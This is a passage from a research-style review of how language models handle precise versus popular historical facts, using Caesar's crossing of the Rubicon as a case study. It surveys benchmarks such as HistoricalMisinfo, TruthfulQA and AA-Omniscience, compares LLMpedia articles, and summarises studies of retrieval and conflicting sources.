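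There are few newer results on history. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of models trained to reason before answering, found no systematic comparison of these models with ordinary ones on historical tasks. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tests recent reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, but it is based on the Chinese imperial examination and measures skill in historical research, not whether a model gives a popular story instead of a precise fact.

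### Contested events and official accounts

Governments and political movements promote some false accounts of the past. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions in a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo. Each event has two short reference accounts. One follows mainstream scholarship, and the other is a documented "revisionist" account, which alters the facts to serve a political or ideological purpose.

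One event is the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, when a tank of radioactive waste exploded in the Soviet Union and contaminated villages across the Urals. In the revisionist account, Soviet officials kept silent or described a small industrial accident, and dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies.

Ortu and colleagues used a model to write 5,500 neutral prompts, one for each event in each of 11 formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label, a social media post and a fact check. They made another set that pushed for the revisionist account, for example by asking for a patriotic perspective or a defence of the country against false accusations. Three models, including the one that wrote the prompts, judged by majority vote whether each response was closer to the factual account. The table shows the percentage of responses judged not to be closer to the factual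 account.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts requesting the revisionist account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 10.6 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.9 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 21.4 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 31.6 | 96.9 |

All five are small or medium-sized models from 2025 or earlier, so current frontier models might do considerably better.

With neutral prompts, only 0.8% to 4.2% of each model's non-factual responses endorsed the revisionist account outright. For Mistral 7B, the worst of the five models, that was a little over 1% of all responses. Much more often, a response left out or softened the worst facts, or treated both accounts as equally valid.

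The format made a large difference. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual responses, while fact checks, structured data records and textbook chapters produced the fewest. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since a 280-character post has little room for detail and a debate prompt asks for an argument on each side. But length probably has a similar effect on other subjects. A model that has only one sentence to date Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon is more likely to write "10 January" than to explain how historians inferred the date.

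When a model writes a patriotic speech in response to a revisionist prompt, it is following an instruction, and the speech doesn't show what the model would have said if simply asked what happened. Ortu and colleagues see the high rates as a serious failure to resist misuse, which is a reasonable concern. For the Rubicon, a more relevant prompt would fall between their two sets, such as a question that innocently assumes the civil war began at the river. The earlier experiments with false presuppositions are closer to that kind of question.

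A revisionist account is also not necessarily the popular one. The dataset includes Holocaust denial, but far more writing describes the Holocaust accurately than denies it, so a model that repeated the most frequent account would get it right. An official account may be the most common one in its own country and language but rare in the English text that many models mostly train on. Ortu and colleagues themselves distinguish their dataset from tests of widely shared misconceptions.

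The Rubicon case is almost the reverse. No government promotes the popular version, and the more precise account of Ariminum comes from a historian who set out to revise the traditional one.

The results for individual countries are weak evidence that models' answers depend on how often an account appears in training text. Models gave non-factual responses to 11.4% of the prompts about Germany and 12.2% of those about Russia and the Soviet Union, but to 38.4% of those about Guinea. Each of these countries has at least 50 events. Iran has the highest rate, 52.7%, but only one event. Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of accurate English-language writing may make a model more likely to repeat other accounts, and Guinea would fit that explanation. But they did not measure how often either account appears in any training text, and the events differ in many other ways.

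HistoricalMisinfo is also a poor test of precision. Its judges were told to overlook missing dates and secondary details, and to accept rough or exaggerated casualty figures as long as a response conveyed how severe the event was. These rules make sense for detecting the denial of atrocities, but they would let many imprecise answers through. The references themselves contain similar errors. One entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual account dates the start of that revolution to 1968. No professional historians helped build the dataset, and only 2 of its 500 events happened before 1800.

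### Common misconceptions, from 2021 to 2025

The best-known test of popular errors is *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and politics. They introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is highly probable given a model's training text. They tested a first set of questions on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, and dropped those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them.

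The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of 250 questions. Because "no comment" counted as true, Lin and colleagues also measured how many answers were both true and informative. On that measure, GPT-3 scored 21% and the person scored 87%.

On TruthfulQA, larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", a larger one said it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Some of the small models' advantage came from true but useless answers like the smallest GPT-3's. However, larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version,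 where vague answers could not earn points.

Lin and colleagues checked whether their questions had merely confused the models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia in the same form, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these controls. They also reworded the original questions, and the scores barely changed. Together these results are good evidence that the misconceptions caused most of the errors. The quiz on the history of mathematics would have been much more informative with similar controls, such as questions about a theorem named after its actual discoverer.

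Scores have risen a great deal since then, and larger models no longer do worse. The January 2025 paper *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, an update by TruthfulQA's creators, judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, was probably close to human performance, while the other models still had room to improve. Even models that had only gone through pretraining now tended to improve with size. However, they scored well below models of the same general ability that had gone through later training, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the improvement.

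The update was partly a response to a flaw in the multiple-choice version. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. For example, several of the wrong options were often paraphrases of one another, so the odd one out was likely to be right. The creators replaced the format with a choice between one true and one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on the new format, and the creators took this as a sign that models had not been exploiting the flaw. This is weak evidence because guessing alone gives 50% with two options and at most 20% with the old format's five or six.

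Models have improved on TruthfulQA, but the improvement may not extend to less familiar stories. Developers know which misconceptions the test covers and, according to the update, may train against TruthfulQA or questions inspired by it. Many web pages also debunk the idea that a broken mirror brings bad luck, while hardly any mention that Caesar's men may have reached Ariminum before he crossed the Rubicon.

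TruthfulQA would miss most of the Rubicon errors. Lin and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, even if it is irrelevant, so "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" would count as a truthful answer to the question about *The Civil War*.

### Factual recall in current models

Tests of short factual questions are more up to date. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that covers many subjects and measures what models can state from their own knowledge. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower the score. Kalai and colleagues recommended this kind of penalty for wrong answers.

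When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%. On questions it did not get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 81% of the time instead of declining, compared with 64% for Grok 4. GPT-5 was therefore wrong on about 49% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%, which puts GPT-5's index near −10 and Grok 4's near zero. Only three models had an index above zero.

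Accuracy has risen quickly since then. A later listing by Artificial Analysis had GPT-5.5 in first place with 57%, and a more recent one had Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%. GPT-6 Astra had the best index in the more recent listing, at 44, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 43. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models now score lower and the new figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

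Memorisation of test questions doesn't seem to explain the gains. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

This progress matters for the Rubicon because a model can't name Hortensius unless it has learned his name. If Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and its index was 43, then it answered about 24% wrongly and declined or partly answered the remaining 9% or so. It therefore still gave wrong answers to nearly three-quarters of the questions it did not get right. Its knowledge had improved much more than its willingness to decline.

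Like the scores in Li's study, the index can't show whether a wrong answer was the popular version or an invention. SimpleQA Verified, the set of factual questions on which Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, has the same limitation when researchers report only how many answers were right. The scientist questions that Hu and colleagues gave to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give better evidence of this, because each one offered a specific tempting alternative, which the models chose in a noticeable minority of cases. A researcher using a test like AA-Omniscience would have to read and sort the wrong answers to find out how many come from a popular version.

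## What two models wrote about the Rubicon from memory

Anyone can read what two models wrote about the Rubicon in LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia of articles that language models wrote using only the knowledge stored in their parameters. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) generated about 1.3 million articles for it between January and March 2026. About a million came from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and most of the rest came from a Llama model and a DeepSeek model.

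Each model's first subject was the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The model proposed section headings, wrote an article to fit them and marked the names in it as links. Software removed duplicates and generic terms, and the remaining names became the next subjects. GPT-5-mini reached the crossing of the Rubicon through its article on Julius Caesar, and DeepSeek reached it through one on the Romans.

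It is unclear which DeepSeek model wrote the second article. The article's page, LLMpedia's front page and *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper also by Saeed and Razniewski, all give the version as V3.2, but the main paper names an earlier release, V3-0324.

Both articles have the title *Crossing the Rubicon*. The table compares GPT-5-mini's article and DeepSeek's article on the five questions.

| Question | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek |
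|---|---|---|
| Who held Ariminum when Caesar reached the river? | No answer; Caesar secures the town after crossing | No answer; Caesar captures the town after crossing |
| What did Caesar say? | The "purported phrase" "alea iacta est" | "Alea iacta est", according to Suetonius and Plutarch |
| On what date did he cross? | January 49 BC | 10 January 49 BC |
| Which modern river is it? | No name, but surveys "have sought the ancient course" | No name, only an "approximate location" |
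| Does Caesar name the Rubicon in *The Civil War*? | No answer | No answer |

### Ariminum and the start of the war

Both articles follow the order of the popular version, in which Caesar crosses the river, the war begins and Ariminum falls. GPT-5-mini's article describes the crossing as "initiating a civil war", and DeepSeek's lists "Start of Caesar's Civil War" as the outcome. Neither article mentions Hortensius or an advance party.

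The models' other articles repeat this order. DeepSeek's LLMpedia article *Caesar's Civil War* dates the start of the war to 10 January 49 BC. In GPT-5-mini's *Civil War between Caesar and Pompey*, also on LLMpedia, hostilities begin with Caesar's decision to cross the Rubicon.

The error is more serious in some claims than in others. It is reasonable to say that the crossing led to the war, and the date the war began depends on what counts as its beginning. But if Badian is right that Hortensius already held Ariminum, DeepSeek's statement that Caesar captured it after crossing is false. Neither article gives readers reason to suspect that anyone had gone ahead of Caesar.

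GPT-5-mini wrote an article called *Quintus Hortensius*, but it is about an orator who died in 50 BC, so he could not have held a town the following January. The lack of an article on the officer is weak evidence of what the model has learned, because LLMpedia's software treats a second person with exactly the same name as a repeat of the first, a flaw that Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge.

GPT-5-mini also made a mistake unrelated to the popular version. It wrote that Caesar "advanced toward Rimini" and secured "towns such as Ariminum", as if these were two places. Yet the same model treats them as one city in LLMpedia's *Ariminum (Rimini)* and wrote "Ariminum (modern Rimini)" in another LLMpedia article, so it could state the fact but did not apply it here.

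The prompt may have contributed. It required 50 to 100 different links in an article on a famous subject, with at least three to five in every sentence, and allowed only proper names. A model can meet that requirement more easily by using two names for the same thing. GPT-5-mini's article lists both "Julius Caesar" and "Gaius Julius Caesar" as participants, and it also uses two names each for Cicero, Cato and Domitius Ahenobarbus. DeepSeek's article has no such pairs, but it has only 52 links, compared with 76 in GPT-5-mini's.

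### The words, the date and the river

GPT-5-mini was right to call the Latin phrase "purported", since Caesar may never have said anything like it. However, in the same sentence it invented support for the phrase by referring to "contemporary witnesses" and claiming that Cicero echoed the remark. Cicero's surviving works do not contain the remark, and Pollio's history is lost.

DeepSeek's answer includes a fair warning that ancient writers "dramatize the moment", but it attributes the best-known wording, the Latin phrase, to Plutarch, who wrote in Greek and specified that Caesar spoke Greek. The remark also appears in *Regum et imperatorum apophthegmata*, a collection of rulers' sayings under Plutarch's name. Frank Cole Babbitt's 1931 translation has a different wording, "Let the die be cast", and Babbitt notes that the same remark appears in Plutarch's lives of Caesar and Pompey.

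DeepSeek gives 10 January as the date twice, without qualification. It was more careful in LLMpedia's *Rubicone*, an article about the river, which has "January 10–11" and says that Caesar "reportedly" spoke the phrase. That article also explains that the ancient course was lost, that Renaissance scholars disagreed about it, and that most people now identify the river with the former Fiumicino. This is close to the precise answer to the fourth question. (The article also puts the river's mouth south of Rimini. It is north of the town, or Caesar would have passed Ariminum before reaching the border.)

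DeepSeek could therefore give better answers about the date and the river than it gave in its article on the crossing. The article's subject may have affected what DeepSeek recalled, much as the starting point of a question affected recall in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. But with only one article on each subject, the difference could also be an accident of wording.

GPT-5-mini gives only the month in its article on the crossing, and only the year in LLMpedia's *Julius Caesar*. "January 49 BC" is correct and avoids false precision, but readers won't learn from it that no ancient author recorded the day. They also can't tell whether the model left out the day out of caution or for brevity. GPT-5-mini also mentions the search for the river's ancient course and the Tabula Peutingeriana, the road map that scholars used in 1991 as evidence for the Fiumicino. It names none of the candidate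 rivers, but readers can tell that the location is uncertain.

The clearest false statement in either article is DeepSeek's claim that Shakespeare "immortalized the moment in his play Julius Caesar". The play opens in 44 BC, about five years after the crossing, and does not show it. This claim is not part of the popular version of the crossing, so a likelier explanation is the strong association between Caesar and Shakespeare, which resembles the shortcuts that Hu and colleagues found with scientists. GPT-5-mini's article and DeepSeek's article on the river also name Shakespeare as one of several writers who supposedly used the phrase.

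### How LLMpedia checks claims

Saeed and Razniewski measured the accuracy of a sample of articles in three steps:

1. A separate model, GPT-4.1 nano, extracts up to ten short factual claims from an article. Its instructions are to skip opinions, vague statements and hedged language.
2. Software looks for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article's own wording cannot influence the search. One version of the check uses the Wikipedia article on the subject. Another uses up to three pages from a list of 133 approved websites.
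3. GPT-4.1 nano labels each claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. It may label a claim refuted only if the evidence contradicts it, never because the evidence is silent.

Of 1,000 randomly sampled GPT-5-mini articles, 567 were about subjects that Wikipedia covered. On average, 68.4% of the claims in those articles were supported, 1.2% were refuted and 30.5% were unverifiable. Most of these subjects were much less famous than the Rubicon. Saeed and Razniewski also used 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia subjects to compare LLMpedia with Grokipedia, another AI-generated encyclopedia, and on those subjects 86.0% of GPT-5-mini's claims were supported. An article about the crossing would probably score closer to 86.0%.

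One person reviewed 99 of the labels, with equal numbers of each kind, and agreed with 87.9% of them. Agreement was lowest for refuted claims, at 81.8%. The labels are therefore reasonably reliable indicators of whether the evidence supports a claim.

The large share of unverifiable claims is harder to interpret. An unverifiable claim may be a true detail that Wikipedia omits or an invention, and the companion paper acknowledges that the evidence cannot distinguish them. It still concludes that a model's main failure in long articles is "silence, not error". An encyclopedia article rarely contradicts an invented detail explicitly, so the 1.2% probably understates how many claims are false.

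### How the popular version can pass the check

The public audit covers only 2,010 subjects, so most LLMpedia articles have never gone through it. Its rules still show how it would probably treat the two articles on the crossing.

A claim can pass because the reference repeats the popular version. National Geographic and World History Encyclopedia are on the list of approved websites. Lillo Redonet's article in National Geographic's history magazine dates the crossing to 10 January. So does a summary on World History Encyclopedia's *All posts tagged: Rubicon* page, which adds that the crossing "triggered civil war in Rome". If the search returned that summary, GPT-4.1 nano should label both DeepSeek's date and its account of how the war began as supported.

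A more precise article could score worse. If a model wrote that Hortensius already held Ariminum when Caesar reached the river, the claim would be unverifiable at best, because the summary does not mention Hortensius. A longer reference might contain both the popular version and its correction, and then a claim based on either could count as supported.

Several of the other errors could also escape:

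- **Shakespeare.** A page about the crossing is unlikely to mention that Shakespeare did *not* portray it. The claim would then be unverifiable instead of refuted.
- **Rimini and Ariminum.** "Caesar advanced toward Rimini" and "Caesar secured Ariminum" are both true. The mistake lies in treating them as different places, and it disappears when the sentence becomes two separate claims.
- **The missing officer.** Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their method does not measure omissions. Leaving out Hortensius costs an article nothing.

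The check also gives little credit for caution. "January 49 BC" and "10 January 49 BC" can both count as one supported claim, although the second is more definite than the evidence. GPT-4.1 nano may skip the "purported" phrase because it is hedged, or extract it as a plain statement that Caesar said it, and in both cases the article would get no credit for the more accurate wording.

DeepSeek's error about Plutarch is the easiest to catch, because a reference showing that Plutarch reported the remark in Greek would contradict it. The check would catch the error only if the claim was among the ten that GPT-4.1 nano extracted and the search found such a reference.

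Despite these weaknesses, the check can expose wrong birthplaces, dates and job titles across thousands of subjects, more than a small team of historians could review by hand. But a high supported rate means only that an article agrees with its references, and on the Rubicon some of those references contain the popular version.

### Why a missing name proves little

Two articles cannot show how often either model gives the popular version. Each comes from one run at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Other prompts, or repeated runs at a higher temperature, might have produced articles that mention Hortensius. GPT-5-mini is also a small model from 2025, so its article is a poor guide to what the best current models would write.

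GPT-5-mini wrote its article at the minimal reasoning setting, but more reasoning might not have helped. In a separate test on 500 articles, raising the setting to low increased the share of refuted claims from 4.5% to 8.2%, which Saeed and Razniewski attribute to extra speculative detail. Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. found that reasoning improved recall, but they asked for single facts, and a model writing a whole article has many more opportunities to add something false.

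Most importantly, nobody asked either model who held Ariminum. The prompt asked for an article of about 700 words that also had to cover the background, consequences and legacy of the crossing. A human writer given the same length could reasonably leave Hortensius out. According to the companion paper, omitting a fact is not evidence that the model lacks it.

The prompt strongly encouraged the models to include proper names. GPT-5-mini named Napoleon Bonaparte, Winston Churchill and Franklin D. Roosevelt, but not the officer Caesar sent ahead. This is weak evidence that the model does not readily produce the officer's name when writing about the Rubicon.

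One could easily test whether each model had learned the name by asking it whom Caesar sent to occupy Ariminum and, in a separate conversation, who held the town when Caesar reached the river.

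## Whether retrieving documents brings out the precise answer

A model that never learned about Hortensius can still name him if a search system puts the right page of Plutarch in its input. But errors at several steps can still produce the popular version. The search query may describe the famous story instead of the question, the search engine may rank retellings of the story first, or the software may take the wrong paragraph from the right page. Even with the right paragraph in its input, the model may follow the other passages or what it learned in training.

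### Rare facts about famous subjects

Early evidence on when retrieval helps comes from PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. They tested ten models, first from memory and then with one paragraph retrieved from Wikipedia.

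On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the strongest model, a version of GPT-3, answered only 19% correctly from memory. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters, did better when given the retrieved paragraph. On popular subjects, however, retrieval sometimes made the large models less accurate, because the paragraph led them to wrong answers on questions they could have answered without it.

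Mallen and colleagues therefore designed a system that searches only when the subject's popularity falls below a threshold. It improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. But a subject's popularity is a poor guide to whether a model can supply a particular fact about it, and the rule would fail on the Ariminum question. Caesar and the Rubicon are both very popular subjects, so the system would skip the search and rely on the model's memory, even though few writers mention what Hortensius did in Ariminum.

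Current assistants usually decide for themselves whether to search. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) cites tests by Kale in which four models ran a search for 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed one. A model that confuses the Ariminum question with the famous story might not search, because it already has a familiar answer.

### From the question to the passages

If the model does search, its query may already contain the wrong answer. Walters and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, whether it was accurate to call Alex Chriss the chief executive of PayPal. The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name with "CEO" and "leadership". It got 18 results, opened none and confirmed the outdated claim.

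In that case the user had supplied the name. A question about the Rubicon can steer a search in the same way. The query "Caesar crosses Rubicon start of civil war" will mostly return pages that tell the story in that order. "Hortensius Ariminum" would find the right passage, but only someone who knew the answer would type it. "Who occupied Ariminum before Caesar arrived" is a good compromise because it includes the distinguishing words but not the name.

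The choice of passage matters too, as two Wikipedia articles show. The article on the crossing begins by saying that it precipitated a civil war. Much further down, it says that the war had already begun by the time Caesar entered Italy, with Hortensius occupying Ariminum. A third passage reverses the geography, saying that Caesar occupied Ariminum before he crossed the river. A system that retrieves one paragraph, as in the PopQA experiments, could return any of these.

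The date causes a similar problem. The article on the crossing says the exact date is unknown and that scholars usually place it on the night of 10 to 11 January, but a later sentence gives 10 January without qualification. Wikipedia's article on the Latin saying also gives 10 January. That article is a good source for Caesar's words because it quotes Plutarch's Greek, but it is a poor source for the date.

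A search can easily miss the precise version when few passages contain it. As an invented example, suppose 10% of the available passages contain it and the system draws five passages independently. The chance that none of the five contains it is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the chance that a majority (at least three) do is under 1%. The table also covers other percentages and a draw of ten passages, where a majority means at least six.

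| Share of passages with the precise version | None of five | Majority of five | None of ten | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.9% | 35% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 17% | 16% | 3% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 0.1% | 38% |

Retrieving more passages makes the precise version more likely to appear at least once, but when that version is rare, it will almost always be outnumbered. A better query increases the share of passages that give the precise version, making it more likely to appear and less likely to be outnumbered. Real searches don't draw passages independently, because web pages contain text copied from one another and search engines return similar pages together. The passages are therefore more likely to all agree, whether on the popular version or the precise one.

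Some systems select passages partly for their agreement. The scoring guide in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) gives a set of documents the maximum 4 points for consistency if its statements about the same fact agree fully, and 1 point if they clearly disagree on a key fact. Penalizing disagreement makes sense when it comes from a page that is wrong. But five pages that all date the crossing of the Rubicon to 10 January would score 4, and replacing one of them with a page that calls the date unknown would probably lower the score.

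*ConflictRAG* (2026) also includes consistency among its five criteria for ranking documents that contradict each other, but warns that it may favour an incorrect majority. In its tests, consistency contributed only 2.1% to accuracy, so a designer could drop it and lose little accuracy. When documents disagree because they describe different periods, *ConflictRAG* ranks the most recent first. That is the right rule for finding the name of a current chief executive, but if a system applied it to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, it would rank a recent magazine article above Plutarch's account.

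### One passage against the model's memory

A model may retrieve a passage that contradicts its own answer. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) studied this conflict with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, and dates, names and places from Wikipedia. They asked six models each question without a document and then with one. They left some documents intact and changed the answer in others, for example by moving a year by 20 to 100 years or multiplying a dose by a factor of 0.1 to 10.

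The table shows how often each model took its answer from the document when either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Followed a wrong document despite knowing the answer | Followed a right document after a wrong answer from memory | Kept its wrong answer despite a right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
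| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% | 4.1% |

These models adopted false claims from documents far too often, but they rarely repeated a wrong answer when a document corrected it. If the same were true for questions about the Rubicon, a single good passage would nearly always be enough to produce the precise answer.

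It may not carry over, because many of the ClashEval questions are obscure. One is about the year of a census that recorded 35 people in an Iranian village. A model probably has no strong memory of that, but it will have seen "alea iacta est" many times. Wu and colleagues found that the more probability a model gave its own answer, the less often it followed the document. The slope ranged from about −0.1 to −0.45. At −0.45, a model that gave its own answer a probability of 90% would follow the document 36 percentage points less often than one that gave its answer 10%. At −0.1, the difference would be 8 points.

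In an experiment with more familiar questions, one model resisted correction much more strongly. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, gave ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) three correct passages after it had answered a question wrongly from memory. Among replies that matched either the passages or its original answer, 50.7% repeated the wrong answer on one set of general-knowledge questions and 39.4% on another. When its original answer was right and the passages were false, only 18.1% and 19.6% of such replies kept the original answer. Jin and colleagues also found that models relied more on memory for more popular subjects.

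The fame of the subjects probably explains some of the large gap between this result and the 5.7% for GPT-3.5 in ClashEval, and scoring may explain some too. On the first set of questions, ChatGPT's answers from memory matched the reference answer exactly only 26% of the time, but on average they contained 60% of its words. If the researchers required an exact match, some of the answers they counted as wrong were correct but longer, and didn't need to change. The seven open models in the study, which gave shorter answers or were less capable, kept their wrong answers on that set in only 1% to 18% of such cases.

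A stronger model might be less likely to change its answer when a document contradicts what it learned in training. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, added false hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "the correct answer is A". In each of four model families, the larger model lost a smaller share of its accuracy than the smaller one. This resistance helps against misinformation, but it could also lead a model to leave out Hortensius, even when a document names him, because his role doesn't fit the familiar story.

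The control experiment is evidence against this worry. With correct hints, all eight models were nearly perfect on all nine benchmarks. One of those was TruthfulQA, so the models must have followed hints that contradicted popular errors they would otherwise have repeated. But a hint that names the right option is much easier to use than a paragraph of Plutarch, which a model has to connect to the question before it can detect a conflict.

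In contrast, the earlier study ConflictBank, as summarised in *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), found that larger models were *more* susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones in the same family. The evidence here gives no firm reason to expect a larger model to reject a correct but unfamiliar source.

Making models follow documents more closely would not be enough either. CoDA's gains on NQ-Swap came from following passages in which researchers had replaced the true answer with another, so a similar method would make a model follow a retelling of the popular story as readily as it follows Plutarch.

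### When the passages disagree

A search about the Rubicon will often return both the popular story and the precise answer. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert examined how 13 open models choose between conflicting sources. They used invented people, buildings and events, so the models had no memory of the right answer. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed on one detail, and the researchers varied the source named above each table.

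Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and preferred both to private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An academic title made only a small difference. Schuster and colleagues did not test scholarly journals, but these preferences would not obviously lead a model to favor Badian's article in *Gnomon* over National Geographic.

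Repetition could reverse the models' preference for better sources. When two social media users gave the same detail in separate tables, every model preferred it to the detail from a government agency, with an average shift of about 34 percentage points. The shift was still 30 points when both tables came from the same user, but only 6 points when both users' names appeared above a single table. Repeated text affected the models much more than the number of independent sources did.

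This is a serious weakness for historical questions. Five web pages that repeat the riverbank scene may all depend on one ancient account, so a historian would not count them as five witnesses. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% in a small Gemma model.

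The test was artificial, since the models had to choose an answer without reasoning first and both details were equally plausible. With real history, a model's memory also plays a part. Jin and colleagues found that models favoured passages that agreed with their memory, as well as the version that appeared more often. Both tendencies would favour the popular version of the Rubicon story.

A good reply doesn't always have to pick a side, but according to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), an ordinary model given conflicting sources picks one without mentioning the disagreement. The paper's method, which combines the documents with the model's prior knowledge, stated the conflict in 38.8% of cases with a Qwen model and 30.5% with a Llama model. On the altered documents from ClashEval, it improved on the ordinary approach by 35.6 and 16.4 points.

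However, the method depends on the model's knowledge being useful. With its preset weighting, the method did worse than the ordinary approach on questions about housing law, where 60% of the Qwen model's own answers were wrong. The Rubicon could easily be another such case, because the model's prior knowledge is likely to include the popular version.

By at least one measure, asking models for balance achieves little. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had three models write short reports from web pages that disagreed about 100 contested questions, then measured the share of claims in each report that some pages supported and others contradicted. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share was 51.3% with a plain prompt and 50.2% with detailed instructions to hedge and point out conflicts. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed instructions raised it from 53.9% to 55.8%.

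Liu and colleagues recognise that the measure may be unfair to careful writing. A good way to explain the disagreement about when Caesar crossed is to attribute one date to one historian and another date to a second. But a report that does this contains two claims, and each conflicts with some of the pages.

On matters of interpretation, the choice of sources can change the whole answer. Triedman and Shmatikov gave nine models arguments on 107 debatable issues and found that one authoritative source could easily change a model's stance. These were questions of opinion, so the finding has little relevance to factual questions such as who held Ariminum. It is more relevant to "When did the civil war begin?", since a model that reads only Badian may adopt his definition of a beginning without telling the user that other definitions exist.

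### Models that search for themselves

Newer systems can search repeatedly, open pages and look for words within them. In principle, such a system could detect that a retelling names no sources, look up Plutarch and find Hortensius there. Walters and colleagues tested how well models use these tools, though with recent facts instead of historical ones. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as football transfers, company figures and drug labels.

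Search made the answers much more accurate. Without it, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 23.3% of the open questions correctly. With its own web search, it correctly answered 93.5% of those it did not decline. Luna and six open-model configurations scored between 85.8% and 95.4% when given the same frozen set of search results.

Most of the remaining problems arose when a model did not read far enough. Luna opened no page in 53.6% of the tasks it did with its own search, relying on the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. Across all the models using the frozen results, answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model read only these extracts and 1.3% of the time when it opened and cited a page. For the open models on sports questions, the rates were 20.2% and 2.1%.

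The models chose when to read, so those comparisons don't prove that reading the page prevented the errors. A more direct test used 50 outdated claims about sport. Gemma-4-31b accepted 14 of them when it had to find the relevant Wikipedia page among the search results, and it opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers put the relevant page in its prompt, it accepted none. For gpt-oss-20b, the errors fell from 11 out of 47 to 1 out of 50. This is strong evidence that these two models could use the page but often failed to open it.

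The small Qwen3-8b improved less, from 16 errors out of 49 to 8, so some models still fail when given the evidence. Walters and colleagues studied such failures by tracking the support for each answer through the model's layers. They gave Qwen3-8b a list of facts that included a footballer's old club, followed by his current Wikipedia page. When the model wrongly answered with the old club, the new club had more support at first in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the final layers, so the page had influenced the model but not enough to change its answer.

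On another task, in which models had to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, repeating the full prompt after each opened page corrected 41 of 157 failures. In a long search, the question can end up thousands of words before the latest page, and repeating it puts the distinguishing words close to where the model answers. The same change might help with "who held Ariminum", although nobody in this study tried it on history.

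A question about the Rubicon is likely to be harder to answer by retrieval than one about a football transfer. A player's current club usually appears in the first line of his Wikipedia page, while Hortensius appears late in a long paragraph well down the article on the crossing. An extract from the article's opening would give only the popular version. For recent facts, a model can also compare the dates of two pages and prefer the later one, but a page's date is almost no help in judging whether its account of 49 BC is right.

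### Popular errors with and without retrieval

Counting how often the same model gives the popular version with and without retrieval would directly test whether retrieval brings out the precise answer, but none of the studies above does this. The closest is *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and write an answer from them, then tested the resulting system on TruthfulQA.

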